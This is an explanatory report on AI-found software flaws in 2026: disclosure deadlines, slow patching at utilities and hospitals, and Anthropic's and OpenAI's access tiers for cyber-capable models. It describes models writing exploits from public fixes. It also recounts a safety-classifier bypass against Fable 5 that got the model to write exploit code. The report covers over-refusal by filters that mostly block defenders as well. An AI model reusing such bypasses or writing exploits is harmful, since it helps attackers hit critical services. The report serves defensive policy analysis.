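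The first good evidence of a successful attack dates from 24 October. Clubic's *PHP2Shell* describes three decoy servers, run by a researcher at the AI search company Perplexity, on which attackers ran commands. The researcher had made the decoys easy targets, so the attacks showed that the method worked but not how often it would work elsewhere. Two days later, CISA listed both flaws as exploited.

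The security company Dream reported that Chinese attackers had broken into 25 servers in a campaign that began on 23 October, two days after the fix. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) says the targets were firewalls from Palo Alto Networks running an outdated system, and that some allegedly belonged to organisations with links to the US government. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Palo Alto's researchers also announced a break-in at a European government, then withdrew the claim because they couldn't confirm that the attackers had used PHP2Shell.

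Three weeks after the release, there were still only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some of the experts in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* thought people had overestimated the danger. That conclusion may be premature, since victims often discover a break-in weeks or months later.

It is harder to say whether anyone attacked before the fix. Barron told Reuters that no exploitation had been reported by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. But Amazon found an attempt against one of its decoys on 17 October, three days before the leak. Both can be true if the attempt failed, and Clubic says the attackers' tools seemed incapable of succeeding. Still, somebody knew enough to try, and Amazon says it's unclear how the attacker got the information, in the advisory quoted by TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP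 security issues days before fix* (2026). It could have come from an earlier leak or an independent discovery, so we can't count the case as a rediscovery.

### PHP under a 30-day deadline

The fix came out 71 days after Calif reported the flaw, within the traditional 90-day deadline. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 September, 41 days before the fix. Anthropic's 14-day extension would have moved that to 24 September, still almost four weeks too early. Anthropic also reserves the right to move a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex, and would surely have done so here. None of Project Zero's listed exceptions would clearly have covered PHP.

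The developers might have finished sooner if they had known they had only 30 days. But they were already treating the repair as their top priority, with help from several large companies, and the Foundation has only one full-time employee.

The same case is also the best argument for deadlines. PHP's developers knew about the problem in 2024 and argued over how to fix it for two years. A publication deadline might have forced them to agree on a fix long before models could turn the problem into a working attack. A strict deadline would probably have helped in 2024 but done harm in 2026, mainly because the developers no longer needed pressure by then.

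### Who looks after the unfixed flaws?

Secrecy gets harder as more people share the secret. Suppose 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. In the PHP case, Linux distributors and other suppliers received the patches in advance so that their users could update on the first day. That is a good reason to share patches, but sharing them also made Chainguard's early release possible.

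Such a group relies only on trust. Its members mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share them. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* notes that the protocol isn't legally binding. A member who breaks it risks losing access to future warnings.

A company that scans thousands of projects has a different problem, because it holds many secrets in one place. Anthropic's collection of unfixed flaws includes many that the company hasn't reported yet. An attacker who stole the collection wouldn't need to search for flaws and would have an explanation of each one. The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger don't add to this risk.

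Google Project Zero reveals a little more by listing each unfixed flaw's vendor, product and deadline in *Reporting Transparency*. One entry is for a flaw in macOS Frameworks, reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Customers can see from this that they should expect an update, but attackers learn almost nothing because the product is so large. A similar entry for the sensor component would be much more useful to attackers, since a model could quickly search its few thousand lines of code.

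Too much secrecy also keeps warnings from people who need them. At first, Anthropic required its Glasswing partners to keep their findings within the programme, so a water utility that found a flaw in a component also used by hospitals could not have warned the hospitals directly. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed this rule in May, and partners may now share findings with regulators, maintainers and others if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

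Governments often get an early warning. OpenAI says cybersecurity agencies took part in the two months of work on PHP, which presumably helped them prepare their alerts. An agency that knows about a flaw early can protect the country's hospitals and power stations. But some governments also run intelligence services that break into foreign computers, and an unfixed flaw is just as useful to those services.

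From 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

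The duty also covers products sold before the act's main requirements take effect in December 2027, so it applies to much of the old equipment in substations. Medical devices are outside the act because they have their own EU rules. Manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that a model has found but nobody has exploited, so the duty would cover very little of Anthropic's collection. It probably wouldn't cover a failed attempt like the one Amazon saw on 17 October either, because it applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw.

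### Flaws that no single vendor can fix

All these rules assume that somebody can write a patch. If the mistake is in a technical standard, every product that follows the standard correctly has the flaw. When a flawed pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give all the maintainers the information and support they need before it publishes, but its policy sets no deadline.

The largest case so far became public on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Mythos Preview found programmers' mistakes in cryptography libraries, but a mathematical weakness remains even when the code is correct, so the cryptographic method itself has to be replaced everywhere.

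The companies told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed to The Record that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

A 30-day deadline would make no sense here. Websites and browsers can change their cryptography fairly quickly, but a smart meter may need new firmware, and some devices can't be updated at all. Saying nothing for the years a full replacement would take is also risky, because two companies found weaknesses of this kind separately and others may well do the same.

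The companies announced that the weaknesses exist but kept the details secret. This gives everyone a reason to hurry, but attackers also learn that there is something to find, as they did from the bare CVE numbers for PHP. A power company can't tell from the statement whether its own meters are affected. It does learn that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies that made the announcement plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

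## Why do fixes reach plants and hospitals slowly?

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given machine. It can last days for a browser that updates itself, while a substation may have to wait for next year's maintenance. Since 2026, attackers have been able to use that time much more effectively.

### From fix to exploit in hours

Working out a flaw from its fix used to be slow work for specialists. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used. In 2020 the security company Mandiant looked at 25 flaws that attackers exploited after a fix was out. Attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

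*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn security fixes into working exploits. Given 18 public fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. Given 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, without source code, it wrote eight more at about $2,000 each.

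Firefox updates itself, so it is close to the best case for defenders. But Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users get the new version, and the median wait for the fixes in this test was 19 days. A model could therefore have finished an exploit before users had an update to install. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, finished exploits that early for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

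These tests leave out much of a real attack. Anthropic's Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser, and the Windows exploits help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets and get in unnoticed. Neither test involved a pump controller or a medical device. Xiao and colleagues still expect such equipment to become more exposed, because it often has fixed maintenance windows and firmware that only the vendor can change. Joyce told Congress that attackers already use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws before owners can patch them, though she gave no figures.

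Operators may not know that a fix is available. The fixes for old versions of DHIS2, for example, came out weeks before the CVE record was published.

### One fix in four services

Suppose the maintainer of the free component for reading sensor messages publishes her one-line fix on 1 March. The component is in a substation controller, the control software of a small waterworks, an infusion pump and a telephone exchange. The operators can't use her fix directly, because each needs an update from the maker of its equipment.

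The makers first have to notice the fix, and many are slow to adopt one even when a tool offers it automatically. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which software projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, but most still kept some outdated components. Each maker then has to build new firmware or software and test it on every model it supports. If all four release their updates on 1 June, attackers will have had the fix for three months before any operator can install an update.

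The power company tests the new firmware on a spare controller with the same settings, since a controller that misjudges a fault could black out a district. To install it, engineers may have to take part of the substation out of service, which they can do only when other lines can carry the load. Power Magazine puts the whole delay at months or years, because vendors and sometimes regulators must also be involved. If this substation has its planned outage every April, the June firmware is installed ten months later.

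Stopping the software is much easier at the waterworks. The operator fills the tank, runs the pump by hand for an hour and updates the computer. But she may never hear about the update, because the vendor sends its notices to the contractor who set up the system years ago and now visits twice a year. Meserole singled out small operators in water, energy and healthcare as particularly exposed. Skilled attackers may once have thought them not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort needed.

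An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, so its maker has to show that new firmware still gives the right dose. The hospital then has to find the pumps, which move between wards, and update each one while no patient is attached to it. A hospital with 600 pumps, whose technicians update 20 a day, needs six working weeks, plus extra time to find the last few pumps. Wireless updates would reduce the walking technicians have to do, but a nurse would still have to free each pump for a restart.

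The telephone company can manage the interruption more easily than the others if its exchange runs as a pair of machines. Engineers update the standby machine at night, move calls to it, and then update the other. They spend most of their time testing beforehand, because the exchange has to work with other companies' equipment and must never drop emergency calls. They will probably start with one region and wait a few days before continuing.

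These timetables are invented, and Power Magazine's range is a trade journal's estimate. The measured delays come from organisations in general.

### How quickly do organisations patch?

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which are the ones most worth fixing. The telecoms company Verizon studied how some 13,000 organisations handled these flaws in 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 to 43 days. According to CyberScoop, the typical organisation also had more of these flaws to fix.

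The 26% counts only flaws that were fixed on every affected machine. A hospital that updates 999 of its 1,000 computers has not fully fixed the flaw, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the machines were open to attack. The security company Qualys, which supplied data for the study, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon.

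Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a case to closing it was only nine days and had not changed. This is probably compatible with Verizon's 43 days, since a flaw isn't fully fixed until the last machine is.

Qualys blames the amount of work. It recorded 68.7 million cases in the first of the four years it compared and 527.3 million in 2025, and the number still unfixed after 28 days grew from 31 million to 184 million. However, the share still unfixed at that point fell from about 45% to about 35%, despite the setback in 2025. The totals may have grown partly because Qualys scanned more machines.

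Abbasi concludes that extra staff can't close the gap and that automated repair is necessary. Qualys sells products for automated repair, but the argument is reasonable for office computers. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines that found silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, while manual updates took 41 days. But automation would do little to speed up fixes at the substation, where the long wait is for the outage.

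The Verizon data predate this year's surge in AI-found flaws, so later results could well be worse. They also leave out anything the scanners couldn't detect, which probably includes many controllers and infusion pumps. Even 43 days is slow compared with attackers. Among flaws that CISA lists within 90 days of their CVE record, the median listing comes two to five days after the record.

### What do the rules require?

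The most detailed patching rule for these services comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026) quotes the version now in force, CIP-007-6. A power company must check at least every 35 days which newly released security patches apply to its systems. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or include it in a dated plan for reducing the risk.

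If the power company in the example made its last check on 31 May, it has until 5 July to look at the controller firmware released on 1 June, and until 9 August to act. By then, the component's fix will have been public for more than five months. The company can also comply without installing the firmware by that date, if it writes a plan that schedules installation for the April outage and describes what it will do in the meantime. The next version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new version keeps both periods and sets no maximum length for a plan, and a manager at the company can approve an extension.

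The rule covers only flaws that have a released patch, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), which advises companies to track the others too. The rule also applies only to systems with a high or medium impact on the grid, which leaves out many smaller sites. In March, FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, approved a separate standard with stronger protections for low-impact systems.

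A commentator on Energy Central objects that the rule ignores risk, so engineers have to spend time on patches for trivial flaws when they could be fixing dangerous ones. That objection is stronger now that vendors release patches by the hundred. But a purely risk-based rule would let a company declare most of its flaws unimportant, and an auditor would find that hard to dispute.

Elsewhere the law says much less about when an operator must install a patch:

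| Law | Main duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of US medical device law (2022) | Makers seeking approval for connected devices must plan for flaws, provide updates and list the software components | Most devices already on the market; whether hospitals install the updates |
| EU NIS2 directive (2022) | Operators in all four sectors must manage cyber risks, including how they handle vulnerabilities | A fixed time for installing patches; most small operators outside telecommunications |
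| America's Water Infrastructure Act (2018) | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to their computers, every five years | Any duty to patch; smaller systems |

Section 524B requires device makers to fix the most dangerous flaws as soon as possible, outside their normal update cycle. For devices already in use, 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged makers to warn customers of an uncontrolled risk within 30 days and deliver a fix within 60. The FDA doesn't usually have to approve a change that only improves security, so the regulator usually isn't the reason a patch is late. Makers do still have to test that a patched device delivers the correct dose.

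US regulators have withdrawn two attempts to improve security at water utilities and telephone companies. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check basic cybersecurity at water utilities, then dropped the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but rescinded the ruling that November. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes US requirements as fragmented and recommends that Congress fund repairs at local utilities. Paying for an extra contractor visit would probably help a small waterworks more than setting a deadline.

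### When there is no fix to install

From March to June, all four operators run software that has a flaw and no update to fix it. Owners of devices whose makers have gone out of business never get an update.

Plants and hospitals first have to find out whether they have the faulty component. A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. A hospital that has one for each type of device can search them all for the component in minutes. It also needs its own inventory of devices, because the maker's list doesn't show which pumps are on which ward. A match still needs investigating, because the maker may have corrected the old version without changing its number, or the device may never use the faulty function.

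Isolation means restricting which machines can reach the device. The power company could let only the sensors and one maintenance computer communicate with its controller, so an attacker would have to break into one of those first. This does not help if the attacker already controls one of them, and a modem that a contractor installed and forgot can give an attacker another way to reach the controller.

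If the operator doesn't need the faulty function, the simplest measure is to switch it off. NERC's rule already requires power companies to disable unneeded network access on many of their systems. Removing unused code also leaves less for attackers to target. Lbath and colleagues cite tests in which tailoring an operating system's kernel to its task removed 50 to 85% of the code and functions open to attack. Manufacturers can remove unused code from sealed devices, though operators seldom can.

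A filter can sometimes stop the attack itself. In this case, a firewall that can parse the sensor messages could drop any with an announced length above 16. That is nearly as good as the real fix if every message passes through the firewall unencrypted. But most flaws are harder to describe in one rule, and a rule that is slightly too strict could block genuine readings.

Replacing a controller removes the flaw permanently, but the new one costs money, also requires an outage, and runs new code that nobody has searched for vulnerabilities yet.

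These measures are popular, but the evidence for them is limited. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for isolating unpatchable systems as weak because they found official advice but no measured results. For inventories, they also found only supportive advice. Both measures make obvious sense, but nobody knows how many attacks they would prevent at a water utility.

### Is it better to hurry or to wait?

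Updates can themselves do serious damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals and emergency call centres. The update contained new data for detecting attacks rather than a fix for a flaw, but a bad patch that reached everyone at once could do the same.

Waiting to test a patch before installing it makes sense only if the test takes less than about f/a days, where f is the chance that the untested patch stops the service and a is the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw on that machine. This assumes that testing would catch every bad patch and that a failed patch does as much harm as an attack.

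If f is 2% and a server on the open internet has a 1% chance of being attacked each day, the limit is two days. For an isolated substation controller with a daily chance of 0.001%, the limit is 2,000 days. An attack is usually worse than a failed patch, because engineers can often restore the old version within hours, while an intruder may stay for months. If an attack is 20 times worse, the limits fall to about two and a half hours for the server and 100 days for the controller.

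The numbers are guesses, and f is especially uncertain. In the research on automated updates that Lbath and colleagues cite, 3% of updates broke the program's build, but developers see such failures before anyone runs the program. A patch that makes an infusion pump slightly inaccurate could go unnoticed for much longer.

Models that turn fixes into exploits within hours raise the attack rate, a, mostly for machines that attackers can reach. Testing a fix for a long time may therefore be reckless for a hospital's web server but sensible for its infusion pumps. Filtering and isolation lower a. If a filter stops nine attacks in ten, the operator can test for ten times as long at the same risk.

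An operator can also limit the harm from a bad patch by installing it in stages. The hospital could update 20 pumps on one ward, check their doses for a few days and then update the other 580. If neither patching nor waiting is acceptable, the remaining choice is to switch the system off, as several governments did with their websites over PHP, but a hospital can't go a day without its infusion pumps.

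## Who is allowed to use the strongest models for defence?

Suppose two people give a model the code of the pumping-station program and ask it to find security flaws. One works for the company that maintains the program. The other stole the code and wants to stop the pumps. They make the same request, and the most helpful answer to both points out the missing check on message length. The thief could also ask for a repair, which would show where the flaw is.

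The model's provider therefore can't decide whether to help based on the request alone. It can refuse anything that looks risky, check who is asking, or run the scan itself and hand over only the results. Anthropic and OpenAI tried all three in 2026.

### What a filter blocks

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter usually gets only harmless help.

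When attackers are rare, even a good filter on security requests blocks mostly defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests come from attackers, and that the filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would stop 99 requests from attackers and 9,999 from legitimate users.

Safeguards on commercial models can hinder defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Aspen Digital reports that the company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers instead.

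### How Anthropic widened access

In April, Anthropic avoided the problem by deciding for itself who could use Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a city's water utility would affect far fewer, though an attack on the maker of its control software might not.

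Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. The 200 it had admitted were at most 0.1% of that number.

A week later it released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the strict filters, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

In August, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 without using the model directly. They select the code and receive a list of flaws, each with a type, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. They can't prompt Mythos 5 to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. However, an attacker who obtains the description of an unfixed flaw could still use it.

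Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of the three tiers that applicants have been able to choose from since 6 October. They are shown here beside OpenAI's two tiers as they stood in late November.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No exploit development or simulated attacks |
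| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Confirming flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | Organisations, governments and individuals | Normal safeguards on the newest models |
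| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research | Organisations and governments | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic expects most utilities to need only Defense Access, and aims to decide on those applications within two days. All three tiers include Mythos models and forbid physical damage and attacks that put a service out of action. Existing Glasswing members move to the top tier.

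By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A contractor who visits a small waterworks twice a year therefore needs a second approval to use his model access on its computers, and the waterworks may receive only finished work that his staff have reviewed.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI opened its scheme earlier than Anthropic and to more people. In February it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave individuals fewer refusals once they had verified their identity. A limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added higher levels of verification, and the highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much narrower release that month.

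By September, OpenAI had renamed the scheme Daybreak and approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. But the contrast with Anthropic has partly reversed. OpenAI now accepts individuals only for Daybreak Blue, which leaves the normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, though only for defensive tasks. Neither company publishes how often it blocks approved users, so it's hard to tell which scheme lets an independent researcher do more.

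Neither scheme lets a member simply pass access on to customers. OpenAI directs companies that want to build that access into their services to a separate partner programme.

As Glasswing partners, Google and Microsoft could search their own code with Mythos Preview, and they also sold access to it through their cloud services. Their cloud customers can now apply for Anthropic's tiers too. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models, but customers of its Bedrock service can't use the tiers until Anthropic finishes a new set of safeguards.

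### Nineteen days without the new models

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold both models from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific reason.

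The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, the trick was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, the same request a maintainer would make.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the demonstration. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But the company was assessing its own product, and the government may have worried about what else the method could get the model to do.

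Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks ordinary programming and debugging more often than before, so defenders get more refusals.

Ten days before the withdrawal, an executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to share powerful new models with the government up to 30 days before release. CSIS supports such a review if it is as transparent as possible. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A company will find it hard to decline a voluntary review when the government has just forced a competitor's models off the market.

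Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a clear and fair process. It has promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and quick notice of serious bypasses. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it is also drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would account for how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would have scored low on how much it added to existing tools.

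Operators can't settle this dispute, but they can prepare to lose access to a restricted model. A hospital that uses one to investigate computer break-ins also needs a second model that it can run itself. Hugging Face found that it needed such a backup.

### Other countries

US companies run the largest access schemes, so other governments have had to ask for access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a June Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) says that Europe's access was arranged only after "a standoff". Because the US government helps review every application for Anthropic's top tier, a European grid operator that wants to simulate the most dangerous attacks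 on its own network also depends on Washington's approval.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA, NATO and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among its users. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Some of these agencies have published results:

- ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes.
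- ENISA and its partner CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.
- Poland's response team found six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. It tested them on real systems, then checked that the maker's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

These good results come from agencies that employ security experts, so they don't show what a waterworks with one technician could do with the same model.

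### Who gains from a head start?

The best argument for restriction is that some defenders can protect far more people than others. If the maintainer of the free sensor-message component gets a strong model first, she can fix the flaw once, for all four services. Giving the model to a thousand utilities at the same time would mostly produce a thousand reports of the same flaw, and she would still have to write the fix. An attacker would also be more likely to gain access to the model by stealing or faking a user's credentials.

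The partners did use their time, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show.

But private companies choose who gets this advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that protects hospitals may lose business to a competitor only because the competitor got approval. Anthropic's April partners included several large security firms, while most small ones had to wait.

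Restricting access can also exclude people who would have found something important. Calif, the small company that found the Java flaw, had access to GPT-6 Cyber, and without that access the flaw might still be there. No selection committee can reliably predict which researcher will look in the right place, especially in a year when newcomers received most of the credits in CVE records.

Both arguments depend on how long attackers have to wait for a comparable model.

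### How quickly do open-weight models follow?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Lbath and colleagues compared the release dates of open and closed models with similar scores on twelve security benchmarks. The open models came out about 8 months later, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months.

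In one comparison the gap was even shorter. GLM 5.3 came out in August, four months after partners got Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested both models on flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM 5.3 was available to everyone two months later.

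People may take longer to put open-weight models to use. Open-weight systems first matched experts' reliability at finding flaws in real software almost 14 months after the first system of any kind did. That figure is an upper limit, because somebody may have done this earlier with an open-weight system without publishing it.

Industrial systems may give defenders a larger lead than browsers do. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on such systems. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model. But that open-weight model also did better than three models the researchers counted as frontier. Frenos hasn't named any of the models, so the results can't be used to estimate the lead in months. The models also only had to plan the attacks, not carry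 them out.

Whether a head start of four or eight months is enough depends on how quickly fixes are released and installed. Based on median times from the Zero Day Initiative and Verizon, releasing a fix and installing it everywhere takes about five months. A four-month head start would end before the typical fix was in place, even if a partner found the flaw on the first day. An eight-month head start would leave about three months to search for flaws.

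Firefox can benefit from either because it updates itself within weeks, but the hypothetical substation can't, because its controller gets the component's fix 13 months after the maintainer releases it.

The strongest restricted models also keep improving. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found in December that OpenAI's newest models were far better than Mythos Preview at finding routes into a network. Each new model can therefore give defenders another few months' lead. But attackers don't need the newest model to find a simple mistake like the missing length check, which last spring's models could find.

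Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting access delays the spread of these abilities "by months only" and that defenders should assume attackers have them. They found no measurement of whether identity checks reduce misuse. The evidence supports a short head start for vendors that can fix and update their products quickly. It gives much less support for excluding other defenders once a comparable open-weight model exists. Both companies have loosened their rules since the summer.

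### A model without an engineer

Suppose the small waterworks now gets Defense Access. The operator has to buy a paid plan and prove her identity, and from 15 December her organisation also needs sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys. These requirements are sensible protection for a powerful tool, but they add work for someone who already runs the pumps.

A defender at an infrastructure operator can use the model to explain an alert, look for weak settings or work out whether a vendor's notice applies to her equipment. But she probably doesn't have the source code of the control software, so she can't run most of the scans these models are known for. If the model does find a flaw in the compiled program, only the vendor can fix it properly.

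Testing the live system is risky as well, because even unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment, as Sabin points out.

Somebody also has to check the results. If a scan produces 100 reports and each takes two hours to check, the operator needs five weeks of full-time work before fixing anything. Aspen Digital warns that giving out models without people to validate the findings "delivers noise without signal".

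OpenAI has recognised part of this problem in its largest offer to such operators. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised model access, training, technical support and partnerships, with priority for water and electricity companies, local governments and others with small budgets. OpenAI aims to use the full amount within six months. Because it sets the prices of its own models and hasn't said how it will divide the total, we can't tell how much will pay for people's time. On the day it announced the offer, OpenAI also released a model that it rates "Critical" for its ability to help attackers, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*.

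OpenAI had earlier made a smaller offer of up to $1 million in credits and technical help to the states and utilities affected by July's attacks on US water systems. OpenAI reports that they found, patched and rechecked flaws without interrupting water service, but it gives no figures.

The new programme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides warnings and security help to thousands of US public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals. An initial group of water systems and local governments gets Daybreak, training, and hands-on help confirming flaws and arranging repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, says it will include organisations of different sizes and levels of experience and publish what they learn. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot lasts six months. It began in September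 at the earliest, so it can't finish before March 2027, around the time OpenAI wants to have spent the $1 billion, and most of the money will be spent before anyone can learn from the full pilot.

The most useful results would be how many flaws participants fixed and how many hours that took, with small utilities listed separately. The number of flaws found would mostly measure the model's ability to find them.

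Price is no longer the main obstacle for public bodies. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026), presumably including towns that run their own waterworks. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports that many utilities also lack workers who know how to protect physical systems.

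### Sharing the work

Much of the checking needs doing only once. If 500 waterworks use the same control software and each spends 200 hours checking the same 100 reports, they spend 100,000 hours in total. A shared team could check them all in 200 hours. If ten of the reports describe real flaws, and each waterworks then needs an hour per flaw to see whether its own settings expose it, the total is 5,200 hours, and each operator does 10 hours of work instead of 200.

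Anthropic's newest programme follows this logic. In *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, Sabin (2026) reports that the company will give models, threat research and on-site engineers to firms that already protect such infrastructure. The first partners include the industrial security company Dragos and two equipment makers, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. Including equipment makers is a good idea because they have the source code and can issue updates. It is unclear who will pay for the computing, or how the partners will test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service.

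Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of suitable models and harnesses, with training for operators and worked examples on real code. It also supports a proposal to connect local groups that already help small organisations, such as university cybersecurity clinics and state volunteer corps. These groups could visit a waterworks and see how its equipment is connected, which a remote scanning team can't do. Volunteers may know little about pumps, so they would need someone from the utility with them.

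Anthropic's $35 million open-source fund consists entirely of model credits, which can't pay for jobs such as testing firmware on a spare controller or replacing a controller whose maker has gone out of business. The public money that CSIS wants from Congress could pay for that work.

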